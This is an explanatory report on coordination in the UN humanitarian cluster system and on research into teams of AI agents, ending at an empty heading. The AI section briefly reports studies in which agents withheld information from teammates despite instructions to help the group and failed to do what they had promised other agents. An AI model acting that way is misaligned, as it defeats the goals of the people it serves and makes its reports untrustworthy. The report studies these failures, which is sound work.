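Land issues could still be overlooked inside the new cluster. At the end of 2024, land had the equivalent of about two full-time staff at global level, out of 34 for the three subjects together. By August 2025, donors had given $1.6 million for land that year, compared with $200 million for shelter. A coordinator under pressure will probably deal with shelter first. The HLP AoR memo *Maintaining Momentum and Focus on Housing, Land and Property* (2025) shows that the land group was already preparing to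 protect its subject during the merger. But having a separate group had not brought in much money either. Land had received under 3 per cent of the funding requested for it, and shelter almost 9 per cent.

The August plan for the cluster's global team is meant to keep the specialists while giving each country a single contact. Four coordinators would each look after a set of countries and know about shelter, camps and land, with separate experts on each subject to support them. This seems sensible because it keeps the division between subjects but makes one person responsible for working across it.

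Moving responsibility for land issues to another cluster also created a new boundary. Someone who forces a widow off her land may also be threatening her, and the eviction and the threats now fall to different clusters. The Global Protection Cluster says it will keep close links with the land specialists, but clusters have always made similar promises to one another.

The mergers also don't reduce the number of pairs of subjects split between clusters. Leaving out early recovery, the old clusters and sub-groups covered 14 subjects, which make 91 pairs. Before the mergers, ten of those pairs lay within a single cluster, all of them in protection. Under the new plan, ten still do: six in protection, three in shelter and one in services. The other 81 cross from one cluster to another, including education with water and education with shelter. This is a rough comparison, because the pairs don't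 matter equally and the old protection sub-groups were looser than a merged team.

Putting the same agency in charge of two areas doesn't always connect them. UNICEF led the water cluster and was also a lead for education, yet the two clusters still overlapped on school toilets. In Bangladesh, UNICEF's own evaluation found that its child protection and education work were poorly connected. Sida and Schenkenberg reasonably infer that if such gaps exist within one organization, they are probably worse between organizations. A merger therefore needs someone whose job includes connecting the merged areas, as well as a shared name and budget.

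If all the clusters merged into one, its lead would be accountable for everything, much as the Humanitarian Coordinator was before 2005, and would have to divide the work again to get it done. A better number is presumably somewhere between one cluster and fifteen groups, but it depends on people's needs, which differ between a flood and a war.

When a need keeps coming up, assigning it to one cluster by rule takes less work than merging clusters. Such a rule already makes the water lead responsible for latrines in camps. A country team could also make the water cluster responsible for school toilets and require the education cluster to report which schools have none. Rules can't cover needs nobody has foreseen, so someone would still have to look for those, as OCHA and the clusters did in Congo.

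## What does coordination cost, and whom does it leave out?

Coordinating aid costs little compared with the aid itself, but it takes a lot of aid workers' time. The clusters have also left out many local organizations and governments. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) stay outside by choice, because close ties to a UN lead could make it harder for them to reach people in a war.

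### Money and time

Donors gave $57 million to the first global appeals, which paid for training, stockpiles and common standards. Logistics got $9.6 million of that and health got $3.5 million. According to Steets and colleagues, coordination within each country costs an additional several million dollars a year. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, clusters requested about $470,000 each for 2010.

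These figures leave out members' time. People who regularly represented their organizations in one or more clusters typically told the evaluators that coordination took about a quarter of their time. If a cluster has 40 such representatives, that equals ten full-time staff. If each cost $50,000 a year, an invented figure, their time would be worth $500,000, slightly more than a Congolese cluster's whole request. This overstates the cost of a single cluster, because some people attended several and some coordination would have happened anyway. But members' time could easily cost as much as everything the figures do include.

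In all six countries that Steets and colleagues studied, aid workers complained that too many meetings took too much time and achieved too little. Some clusters spent much of their time answering requests from OCHA and funding bodies. Others, such as Haiti's nutrition cluster, met irregularly or not at all. Members were happier with clusters that dealt with practical questions. They liked Myanmar's health cluster because it made joint decisions, and Uganda's food cluster because it concentrated on action.

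Smaller meetings would save time. A two-hour meeting with one person from each of 40 organizations takes 80 hours of work, while a meeting with only the six organizations working near a dry district takes 12. But the coordinator may not know which six to invite, and the organization with spare trucks may be among the other 34. The evaluators thought clusters should generally accept slower meetings to include more people, and should involve national organizations even in a sudden emergency.

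Steets and colleagues also point out that donors and agencies pay for coordination, while the people and countries in a crisis would suffer without it. A donor that stops paying for a coordinator sees the saving in its next budget, but a family without water is unlikely to trace the problem to that decision and has no way to reverse it. Donors may therefore underfund coordination that is worth the money. However, a coordinator's salary may come out of money that would otherwise buy water, in which case coordination that achieves nothing also harms the people affected by the crisis.

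### Coordinators with two jobs

Many clusters now lack the staff to coordinate properly. OCHA's *The Pulse of Humanitarian Coordination 2024* (2025) found that only 64 per cent of national clusters had dedicated coordinators in 2024, down from 71 per cent in 2023, and 50 per cent had dedicated information staff, down from 52 per cent. Below national level, where much of the practical work happens, only 25 per cent had a dedicated coordinator. Staffing varied widely between countries. Sudan, then the site of a system-wide scale-up, rose from 77 to 92 per cent, while Niger fell from 44 to 10 per cent, according to Humanitarian Action. The survey covered 222 of 271 clusters, so the true averages may differ somewhat.

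Where there is no dedicated coordinator, somebody usually does the job on top of another one. Aid workers call this "double-hatting", and 61 per cent of coordinators below national level were doing it in 2024. It creates a conflict of interest for a coordinator who also runs her agency's programme, and it leaves coordinators short of time.

Suppose the coordinator of a water cluster needs 40 hours a week to do her job. Meetings and minutes take 15, requests from OCHA and donors take 10, and updating the map and calling organizations about gaps takes 15. If her agency also has her run a programme that takes 20 hours, she has 20 left for the cluster. The meetings and requests have deadlines and take 25 hours, so she will probably rush them and drop the map and the calls, which are the work most likely to get water to a neglected district. The cluster will still have a coordinator and a schedule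 of meetings, so the loss may be hard to see from the capital.

Double-hatting can still be reasonable where a cluster has little to do. Chaiban and Waaijman would allow it below the national level in specific circumstances, with safeguards.

The funding cuts of 2025 made it much more likely that coordination without dedicated staff would become normal. OCHA's *The Pulse of Coordination 2024*, the survey's executive summary, projected cuts of 56 per cent in dedicated coordinators and 64 per cent in dedicated information staff, both deeper than the cuts across the aid system as a whole. It projected that by the end of 2025 only 36 per cent of coordinator capacity and 25 per cent of information capacity would be dedicated, down from a separate 2024 baseline of 69 and 63 per cent. Even from that baseline, the dedicated share of coordinator capacity would fall by about 48 per cent, not 56, so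 the size of the cuts is approximate.

These figures are forecasts that OCHA collected from the global clusters' coordinators in June and August 2025, when budgets were still changing. The coordinators warned that the reality might be worse, though they had an interest in drawing attention to cuts in their own field. Even if the cuts turned out half as deep, many countries would have lost the people who keep the map current and remember what the cluster agreed last year.

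### Local organizations and governments

Local and national NGOs often brought a broader view of the crisis to the clusters they joined. But in most of the countries that Steets and colleagues visited, few joined. Clusters often met in the capital, which village organizations couldn't easily reach, and used English or French and a lot of jargon. They sent out information over the internet, and some local NGOs didn't know the meetings existed.

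Time was also a bigger obstacle for local organizations. A quarter of one person's time matters little to an international NGO with 200 staff in the country, but a local organization with four staff would be giving up a sixteenth of its staff time. It might get little in return, because many clusters spent their meetings preparing funding appeals that passed only marginal amounts to local groups. One respondent to the evaluators' survey described meetings at which members voted publicly on each organization's proposal, approving those from large, well-known organizations at once and eliminating those from local ones.

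Clusters sometimes left out governments too. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, Uganda and the occupied Palestinian territory, aid agencies barely consulted the authorities before introducing clusters, which then undermined local efforts to coordinate. Haiti's water cluster met at the same time as the national meetings on water, so nobody could attend both. MSF staff who studied the reforms in 2006 and 2007 described a similar problem in Liberia in the Humanitarian Practice Network's *UN humanitarian reforms*. The cluster system was meant to reduce duplication, but Liberia's health cluster duplicated a government committee on health services and added another set of meetings to those of an NGO-led health forum and groups for particular diseases.

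Steets and colleagues offer several explanations. Existing forums were often weak, and some governments couldn't have taken on the work. Agencies in a hurry didn't check what was already there, and international staff had few incentives to join a local system. Assigning leads in advance also contributes to the problem. Using the same sectors and lead agencies in every country lets everyone know what to expect, but makes it harder to fit in with local arrangements that divide the work differently. Even agencies that weren't protecting their own position could neglect those arrangements by following the global plan too closely.

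Clusters could also build on existing local structures. In the Palestinian territory, the water cluster used e-WASH, a water and sanitation forum already run by local civil society organizations, as its base and worked closely with Gaza's water authority. In Myanmar, local hubs and an officer who worked with NGOs helped more local organizations take part, which led to partnerships and stronger local capacity. The camp cluster in North Kivu met inside different camps so that residents' representatives could attend. In the evaluators' survey, 46 per cent of respondents thought clusters had made it easier to involve governments.

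### How many local organizations take part?

Defenders of the clusters can point to a much larger local membership today. OCHA's survey counted just over 19,000 partners in 2024, of which 47 per cent, or about 9,000, were local and national NGOs. Adding every local authority and every Red Cross or Red Crescent member brings the number to about 10,000. Chaiban and Waaijman, who call clusters one of the most inclusive parts of the aid system, say over 20,000 national entities take part. That number seems to be a mistake, since the survey's 2023 total of 20,006 covered partners of all kinds, including UN agencies, international NGOs and donors.

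Even the 9,000 figure may include many organizations more than once, because an NGO can belong to several clusters. IASC's *Local and National Actors Speak Out* (2025), a survey for the Reset, found that responding organizations were active in six clusters on average. If all local NGOs were that active, 9,000 memberships would represent only 1,500 organizations. The real number is probably higher, since more active members are more likely to answer a survey about clusters.

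Local organizations still participate substantially in clusters, but membership is a poor measure of influence. Local and national NGOs held only 7 per cent of leadership roles (leads, co-leads and co-chairs) in national clusters in 2024, according to Humanitarian Action. UN bodies held 53 per cent and international NGOs 25 per cent. Local and national NGOs had about 11 per cent of the seats in the Humanitarian Country Teams, which advise on which clusters a country needs.

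### What the Reset promises

The Humanitarian Reset is meant to change this. Chaiban and Waaijman recommend that local and national organizations, especially those led by women, lead or help lead coordination groups from the start of a response wherever feasible. They also want more money to go to local organizations, including for coordination, with a protected share for overheads. An unpaid co-lead may have to choose between running a cluster and running its own programmes.

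Local organizations seem to want to lead. In April 2025, an IASC survey collected 1,046 usable responses from 41 countries. Respondents ranked seven ideas for giving local organizations a bigger role, putting a requirement for local leadership first and mandatory inclusion in decision-making sixth. Perhaps they had found that inclusion without power achieved little, but the survey didn't collect reasons. It also reached only organizations already active in clusters, and the IASC acknowledges that the group that designed it and analysed the answers included no local or national organizations.

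The Reset also left one area of work without a lead, a problem the cluster approach was supposed to solve. According to ICVA's *A strategic briefing for NGOs* (2025), the Reset had ten workstreams. Most had a named person or group in charge and a few were collective responsibilities, but the one on a response led by local and national people had no lead, work plan or clear measures of success. Civil society groups in West and Central Africa complained that the promised consultations with local NGOs, authorities and communities had not meaningfully taken place.

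There is little evidence of delivery in 2026 so far. On 27 February, the Emergency Relief Coordinator and senior officials from four UN agencies briefed the General Assembly on a related package of reforms, the New Humanitarian Compact. *UN unveils bold overhaul of strained humanitarian system* (UN News, 2026) lists measures including joining up supply chains, sharing data and clarifying which UN agency does what, but none that gives local organizations a larger role in leadership. However, the package mainly concerns how UN agencies work with each other, and a country team could have appointed a local co-lead without anyone mentioning it in New York. A rise in local organizations' 7 per cent share of leadership roles would be much better evidence.

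### Staying outside on purpose

The ICRC told the IASC in 2006 that it was not taking part in the clusters. In comments to the British government, ICRC (2013) said that integration with the wider aid system was not one of its goals. How closely it works with others depends on the needs and politics of each place, and on its duty to remain neutral and independent. It also argued that people benefit from having different kinds of aid organization, but accepted that all of them, including itself, are obliged to share information and coordinate.

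Neutrality means not taking sides in a conflict, and independence means deciding for oneself whom to help and how. Aid organizations can find it hard to maintain both under a cluster lead that answers to a UN official who also has a political role, as Heath argued about NGOs. For example, the ICRC may need rebels' consent to reach wounded people while a UN peacekeeping mission is supporting the government against those rebels.

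Sharing information can be dangerous too. A protection cluster collects reports of attacks on civilians, and the UN human rights official who attends its meetings may also work for the peacekeeping mission. Steets and colleagues report that the ICRC withdrew from Haiti's protection cluster because the cluster was linked to the peacekeeping mission there.

MSF also cites independence and neutrality as reasons for staying out. In a Humanitarian Practice Network article that was not an official MSF position, MSF staff worried that joint plans and joint funding would pull aid towards the UN's political aims. In Uganda, the European Commission's aid department would fund its partners only if their proposals fitted the clusters' strategies. Cluster membership is voluntary, but an NGO that depends on such a donor can't easily ignore a cluster's plan.

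Their most striking example comes from Guiglo, a town in Côte d'Ivoire. In January 2006, rioters angry about the UN's part in the country's politics looted and damaged UN and NGO offices. They left MSF alone, and both MSF and the ICRC were working again the next day. This supports keeping a distance from the UN, but it is weak evidence about clusters, which were just starting. The example also covers only one town, and the rioters may have spared MSF for other reasons.

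A similar problem could arise in the invented district without clean water. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the armed group controlling the road will turn back the trucks of UNICEF and every other cluster member. If all the aid organizations belong to the cluster, that is also the chance that the district gets no deliveries. If one organization stays outside and the group decides about it separately, with the same odds, the chance falls to 9 per cent. So it can be worth having a capable organization outside the cluster even if every member is competent and well-meaning.

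The cluster loses less than one might expect when an organization stays outside, because the lead couldn't have given it orders even if it had joined. ICVA's *Understanding and influencing the IASC system at country-level* (2025) notes that closer coordination reduces an organization's autonomy, but that an organization that values its independence can still adjust where it works or what it does so that its work complements that of others. If MSF tells the health cluster where its clinics are, the cluster can ask other organizations to work elsewhere. This works less well for protection, where MSF or the ICRC may need to keep the information private.

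An organization that stays outside the clusters can still depend on others. Hofman argues in *When MSF realised it was the “international community” all along* that the recent cuts in American aid showed how much MSF relies on others, although it doesn't depend on American government money. It needs vaccines, humanitarian flights and health workers that the wider aid system helps provide.

### Why temporary clusters stay open

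Clusters are supposed to hand over their work and close. According to Humanitarian Action, 93 per cent had terms of reference and 85 per cent had a strategy in 2024, but only 17 per cent had a transition plan.

Chaiban and Waaijman blame weak enforcement and "misaligned incentives" for clusters staying open too long. The people best placed to close a cluster often have reasons to keep it open. Some of the lead agency's staff depend on the cluster for their jobs, and members may use the cluster's plans to raise money. A Humanitarian Coordinator who closes a cluster too early may be blamed if a new emergency follows, but is unlikely to get much credit for closing one on time.

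There are also good reasons to delay closing a cluster. A government that is fighting some of its own citizens may be a poor choice to coordinate aid for them. Elsewhere the government may be willing but have no money for the work. Suppose a cluster costs $470,000 a year and a ministry could do the same work for $150,000. Handing the work over would save $320,000 a year. But if the cluster is paid for from an emergency budget that can't fund ministries, the ministry would get none of the money when the cluster closed. Keeping the cluster open would be wasteful, but closing it would leave nobody coordinating the sector.

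Planning a cluster's exit late makes this worse. Steets and colleagues found that in most of the countries they studied, though not in Myanmar, clusters had no exit strategy or developed one too late, and so neglected the government's involvement. If a cluster starts planning only when it wants to leave, there may be nobody ready to take over.

Under the Reset proposal, each cluster would have a transition plan with a budget from the day it opened, and reviewers would regularly check whether the country still needed the cluster. Appraisals of Humanitarian Coordinators and lead agencies would consider progress on handovers. This would at least give them a reason to close clusters, provided that poor appraisals had consequences, which they rarely did for weak leads in the past.

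Clusters may run out of money before they can be handed over. In 2025, a group of agencies' emergency directors proposed speeding up the transition in eight countries, including Cameroon, Colombia and Nigeria, according to ICVA. OCHA projected that by January 2026 Cameroon's national clusters would have no dedicated coordinators or information staff. Colombia would have 10 per cent of its coordinators and no information staff, and Nigeria would have 31 per cent of its coordinators and 15 per cent of its information staff. For a handover, someone has to train officials, pass on the maps and contacts, and find money for whoever comes next. In these countries, the people who would do this were likely to leave before they finished.

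## How do teams of AI agents perform with and without assigned roles?

Teams of AI agents usually do better when someone divides the work in advance than when the agents divide it themselves, if the job splits into separate parts. On many jobs, though, one agent does about as well as a team and costs less. Dividing the work also doesn't prevent a common failure, in which two agents finish their parts but the parts don't work together.

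### How several agents share a job

Each agent in these studies is a language model working in a loop. It reads its instructions, takes a step such as searching the web or editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next step. When several agents work on one job, each normally has its own instructions and its own record of what it has done. An agent learns what the others are doing only from messages or shared files.

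*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares the main ways to organize a team of AI agents. Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers. Peers exchange messages until they reach a common answer. A lead agent, often called an orchestrator, divides the job among subagents and checks what they send back. Hybrid teams have a lead but also let the subagents talk to each other.

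In most experiments all the agents work for one user, so they have no rival budgets or reputations to protect. But a user's goal is much narrower than helping people in general, which would require agents to decide whose needs come first. Agents don't have to make that decision in a coding test.

### Assigning tasks or letting agents claim them

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of assignment. Teams of one to five identical agents, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2, wrote a mathematics library, analysed simulated data and drew a picture in code. Each job had twenty parts, each with its own tests. In one experiment, every part was assigned to a particular agent in advance. In the other, the agents chose their own parts while messaging each other.

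Teams with assigned parts worked at a median of 1.36 times the speed of a single agent, and teams that chose their own parts at 0.88 times. A job that takes one agent an hour would take about 44 minutes with assigned parts and 68 minutes without. The self-organizing teams also failed a median of 19 tests along the way, compared with 4 for teams with assigned parts. Their agents edited the same file at the same time and overwrote each other's changes, rewrote files a teammate had finished, or started parts before the parts they depended on existed. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds without finishing anything.

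Assignment can't speed up work that has to happen in order. If a share *p* of a job can run in parallel, *s* agents can make the job at most

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast, a limit known as Amdahl's law. With five agents, that is 3.6 times if 90 per cent of the job can run in parallel, 1.7 times if half can, and 1.2 times if a fifth can. The teams with assigned parts broadly followed this pattern, though they mostly fell short of the limit.

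Fixed assignments made teams more vulnerable to slow members. The gap between the slowest agent and the average was 2.64 seconds in teams with assigned parts and 1.42 seconds in teams without them, where a faster agent could pick up unfinished work. A few seconds hardly matter, but the same weakness could cause serious delays when each part takes hours.

The comparison overstates the benefit of assigning roles, because the researchers knew which parts of the work depended on which and divided it for the agents. A lead agent would have had to work this out for itself, which would have taken some effort, and might have got it wrong. The self-organizing teams also had no clear procedure for claiming a part, and a simple reservation system might have prevented many of their collisions.

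### Reserved tasks and avoided tasks

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, tried a reservation system on much larger projects. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), writes that the company first gave all its agents equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, then locked a task so no other agent could take it. Some agents held their locks too long or never released them, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three.

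Cursor replaced the locks with a rule that rejected an agent's entry if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked more reliably, but the agents made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks. No agent took responsibility for a hard problem from start to finish.

The company then separated planners from workers. Planners kept exploring the code and creating tasks. Each worker finished one task at a time and ignored everything else. After each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems. Hundreds of workers could run at once with few conflicts, and in close to a week the agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser.

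Cursor's workers still picked up their own tasks. The main change was that some agents now had the job of deciding what needed doing, including the hard parts. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured a different benefit, since their experiments started with a complete list of twenty parts.

Lin's account is a company's description of its own system, not a controlled comparison, and the amount of code the agents wrote, a million lines, doesn't show that the browser is good. Cursor also restarted its agents regularly, rewrote their instructions extensively, and chose different models for different roles. GPT-5.2 kept working on long jobs, whereas Opus 4.5 tended to stop early. Cursor added an integrator role to check quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented.

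### Vague assignments

Agents can duplicate each other's work even when a lead agent assigns their tasks. The Research feature in Anthropic's Claude has a lead agent that sends subagents to look into different parts of a question. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025), subagents duplicated each other's searches when the lead's instructions were vague. Three identical agents told only to research a topic may well all start in the same obvious place.

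Clearer roles also helped in older systems. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of more than 1,600 runs in seven popular systems, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Needless repetition of finished steps made up 15.7 per cent of the failures recorded. In one system, describing each agent's role more clearly raised the success rate by 9.4 per cent.

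Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's own research tests, according to a summary by the software company ZenML. This is weak evidence that assigning roles helps, because the amount of text the models processed explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The team may have done better mainly because it searched more.

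### A lead agent or talkative peers?

Kim and colleagues avoided that problem by giving single agents and teams the same total budget. They tested nine models, ranging from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5. Most teams had three agents, not counting the lead if there was one. The table shows average success rates (%) on five of the six sets of tasks.

| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Peers who talk | Lead and subagents |
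|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| Web research | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |

Teams of peers and teams with a lead both did better than independent agents on all five tasks, but neither was consistently better than the other. Teams with a lead scored one or two points higher on financial analysis and bug fixing, while peers scored three to five points higher on the other three tasks. Three newer models, tested only on web research, also gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 scored 48 per cent with either arrangement, Gemini 3 Pro did better with peers (50 against 44), and Gemini 3 Flash did better with a lead (48 against 40).

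These results seem to conflict with those of Mieczkowski and colleagues, but the peers in the two studies were doing different things. In Kim and colleagues' study, they debated a common answer over three rounds, so they had less need to divide up jobs. A lead in this study also checked its subagents' work, which may explain any advantage it had.

### When one agent is enough

The Minecraft tasks show how dividing a job can hurt performance. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six pieces of diorite in the right places and crafts the wall. A team with a lead had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Only the crafting needed its own agent, since looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent could see the inventory. Financial analysis suits a team better, because one agent can read official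 filings while another reads the news.

Adding agents also tended to bring little benefit once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. Kim and colleagues consider this their most reliable finding. However, their budgets were small, averaging 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The more tokens a team used on messages, the fewer it had left for the task, so messaging might hurt a team less if it had a larger budget.

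*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models on much longer jobs. The agents had to build whole programs from a description, and hidden tests scored the results. Either one agent worked alone, or a main agent could start up to 20 subagents at once and decided for itself how to divide the work. The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each of two collections.

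Subagents raised the test pass rate by only about 1 to 5 percentage points with GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. At equal cost, a single agent did at least as well as one with subagents. A smaller trial with Claude Opus 5.5 gave similar results.

The gain from subagents was larger on hard tasks, but much of it came from extra checking. On atlas, a task that required rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 per cent of the tests alone and 77 per cent with subagents. When the researchers told the single agent to examine the original program thoroughly before starting and to check its version against it, it reached 75 per cent for a fraction of the team's cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 per cent alone, and subagents added only 2 points.

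Subagents also benefited from starting with an empty record, while a single agent with a long record kept making small changes to the same code with little improvement. Teams divided their code into more files. On three hard tasks where both ran for up to 20 hours of agent time, the team eventually overtook the single agent at equal cost, unless the team's code broke. But restarting the single agent with an empty record sped up its early progress, and on some tasks it split its code into files on its own. So a single agent can get some of these benefits without a team.

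### Where two agents' work meets

Coding agents increasingly work side by side, whether or not anyone planned it. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a collection of 33,596 changes that agents proposed to software projects, 79 per cent of which were open at the same time as another agent's proposal. In a sample of 601 overlapping pairs of proposals from the same kind of agent, 20 per cent had conflicting edits.

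*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks in which each agent had to add its own feature to a separate copy of the same program. The researchers then merged the two copies. Each agent had clearly assigned work, but neither was specifically responsible for making the features fit together. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that built both features.

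The agents could message each other, and some spent as much as 20 per cent of their steps doing so. Messages reduced clashing edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

Larger teams did worse in a small trial with 46 tasks. Success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Some decline was to be expected if each extra agent added another feature that had to work. If two features succeed or fail independently and both work 68.6 per cent of the time, each works about 83 per cent of the time. At that rate, three would all work 57 per cent of the time and four 47 per cent. The actual results were well below this, so the larger teams probably also had more trouble coordinating.

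The problem persists in newer models. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents requests from different programmers who might not know about each other. The agents didn't share a user's goal, but the researchers made sure that one program could satisfy both requests. For example, one programmer might want a list sorted ignoring capitalization, and the other might want an option to sort it in descending order. The same code can do both, but the agents will clash if each rewrites the sorting command for its own programmer.

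With Claude Opus 4.8, one agent given both requests satisfied them in 62 per cent of the cases that required incompatible edits and 86 per cent of those where two pieces of code had to fit together. When it could also use the tests to find mistakes, it reached 98 and 100 per cent. Two agents working at the same time, unaware of each other, satisfied both requests in only 16 and 57 per cent. Telling an agent that another existed didn't help significantly, and letting the agents exchange messages closed only a small part of the gap.

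Agents that took turns, each starting from the other's finished work, succeeded about half the time. But taking turns is slow in a large team, because each of 100 agents might have to wait for the other 99. Giving all the work to one agent has a similar drawback, because somebody must first collect requests from possibly thousands of programmers.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) proposes dividing the work beforehand. A planner would assign separate parts of the code to agents running at the same time, and a change that other changes depend on would go in first. This should prevent many collisions, but it can't fully separate two requests that concern the same sorting command. One agent would still have to write the combined version, or two would have to agree on it.

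### When agents already have the information

Missing information explains only some of these failures. Khatua and colleagues manually examined 50 failed attempts. In 26 per cent, the main cause was poor communication, such as a question that got no answer. In 42 per cent, one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't. In the remaining 32 per cent, an agent didn't do what it had promised. Mediratta and colleagues likewise found that agents often raised the right subjects but read messages too late, or agreed on a design and didn't follow it.

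The agents in Khatua and colleagues' tests couldn't see each other's work directly, so better access might still have prevented some of these failures. *Theory of Scene* (2026) comes closer to a case in which everyone knows everything, because its agents all had the same view of the situation. The agents were also identical, and they repeatedly chose the same target. In a cooking game, they all went to the same station, and none of them prepared the ingredients it needed. Asking each agent to predict the others didn't solve this, because an agent that can't choose between two equally good targets can't predict which one its copy will choose. Regan described the same tie between equally able helpers.

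The agents did better with a method that had them divide the work at each step based on the current situation. The other methods could have used a difference between the agents but did not. Labels such as "agent 1" and "agent 2" may therefore help little unless the agents also have a rule for matching each label to a separate job.

Other failures are harder to blame on information or ties. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), eight models had to maximize their group's total revenue. Each agent needed information that others held, and agents lost nothing by sending it. Some models reached about 80 per cent of the best possible result, but others stayed below 20 per cent, partly because agents withheld information or sent it late. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative.

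Such behaviour may be rarer in ordinary use. Withheld information accounted for only 0.85 per cent of the failures that Cemri and colleagues recorded, though they studied older models on different tasks. Still, the agents in the revenue game had explicit instructions to help the group, and some models didn't follow them even when they would have lost nothing by doing so.

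## What does the cluster approach suggest for organizing many beneficent AI agents?

AI agents that share a goal probably need assigned leads less often than aid organizations do, because they can exchange information in seconds and one operator may be able to command them all. They still need someone to look for work that no agent has taken, and to decide who acts when the agents belong to different owners. This analogy depends on how similar AI agents are to aid organizations.

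### How AI agents differ from aid organizations

| How AI agents may differ | Reason for having leads that this weakens | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| They share what they know almost instantly | A lead collects reports and keeps the map current | Agents can't share information that none of them has gathered |
| They have no budgets or reputations to protect | A lead's duty draws attention to unpopular work | Their owners may have both |
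| An operator can copy and reassign them cheaply | A standing lead can train staff before an emergency | Copies tend to make the same choices |
| One operator can command them all | Independent organizations need a default that they agreed in advance | Agents of different companies have no common commander |

These differences are largest for a team that works for one user. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect agents in future online markets to act for different people and organizations, whose aims the other agents may not know. Two teams working for different users could have much the same trouble as two NGOs.

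Their paper proposes rules for how agents should hand work to one another. It draws on research on human organizations, including management theory and studies of how differences in rank stop people in aviation and medicine from speaking up, but it doesn't use aid agencies as a model. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) comes closer, with a design for disaster response in which a lead agency's mobile command post coordinates specialized AI agents, but the lead is a human agency running its own system. *Multi-AI Complex Systems in Humanitarian Response* (2022) is about AI systems that interact within aid work. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends assigning responsibilities before a crisis, as other fields do, but for the companies that develop AI rather than for AI agents.

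None of these works appears to treat the clusters as a model for AI agents, so any lesson from the clusters rests on analogy and on experiments that researchers designed for other purposes.

### Ten identical agents, ten districts

Suppose ten copies of one model face ten districts in equal need. Each copy goes to the neediest district and breaks ties alphabetically, so all ten go to the same district and the other nine districts get nothing. If the copies had picked at random, they would have covered 6.5 districts on average.

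Better information doesn't help here and can even do harm, because ten aid organizations with ten different, faulty maps would at least go to different places by accident. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that share a limited resource. If they randomize independently, they overload it at a predictable rate, but if they reason alike from the same history, they tend to move together. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives a simple example of two identical robots that start midway between two charging bays and always head for the same one.

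AI agents have already duplicated each other's work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. At first there were hundreds of separate failing tests, so each agent could pick a different one. But compiling Linux was one giant task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini got around this by having an established compiler handle most of the files, chosen at random, so that each agent ran into different bugs.

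Newer models can sometimes avoid the problem without help. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested copies of thirteen models in games where they couldn't communicate. In two-player games that reward different choices, several small models scored close to the worst possible result, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did far better. But each copy had to avoid matching only one other, and the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" may have helped them divide the options. The researchers left Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the larger team games because of the cost.

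One simple way to divide the work is to number the agents and have agent 3 take the third district on the list. The rule linking numbers to districts matters as much as the numbers. In *Theory of Scene*, two agents labelled "Leader" and "Follower" completed none of the tasks that required them to split up when the models ran without randomness, because neither label determined who took which target. Agents succeeded 99.6 per cent of the time when they worked out a division from the shared situation and each took the part that matched its label, compared with 71.1 per cent when they tried to predict each other.

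So identical agents need roles, but they don't need a lead to assign them. The case for a lead is stronger when the agents have different owners. Suppose two companies send five agents each. One company ranks districts by deaths and the other by the number of people without water, and each sends its agents to its own top five. If three districts appear on both lists, the ten agents cover seven districts and leave three empty, even though both companies want only to help.

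Numbering has the same limit as drawing lots, because it divides only the needs that somebody has already noticed.

### One answerable agent for each area

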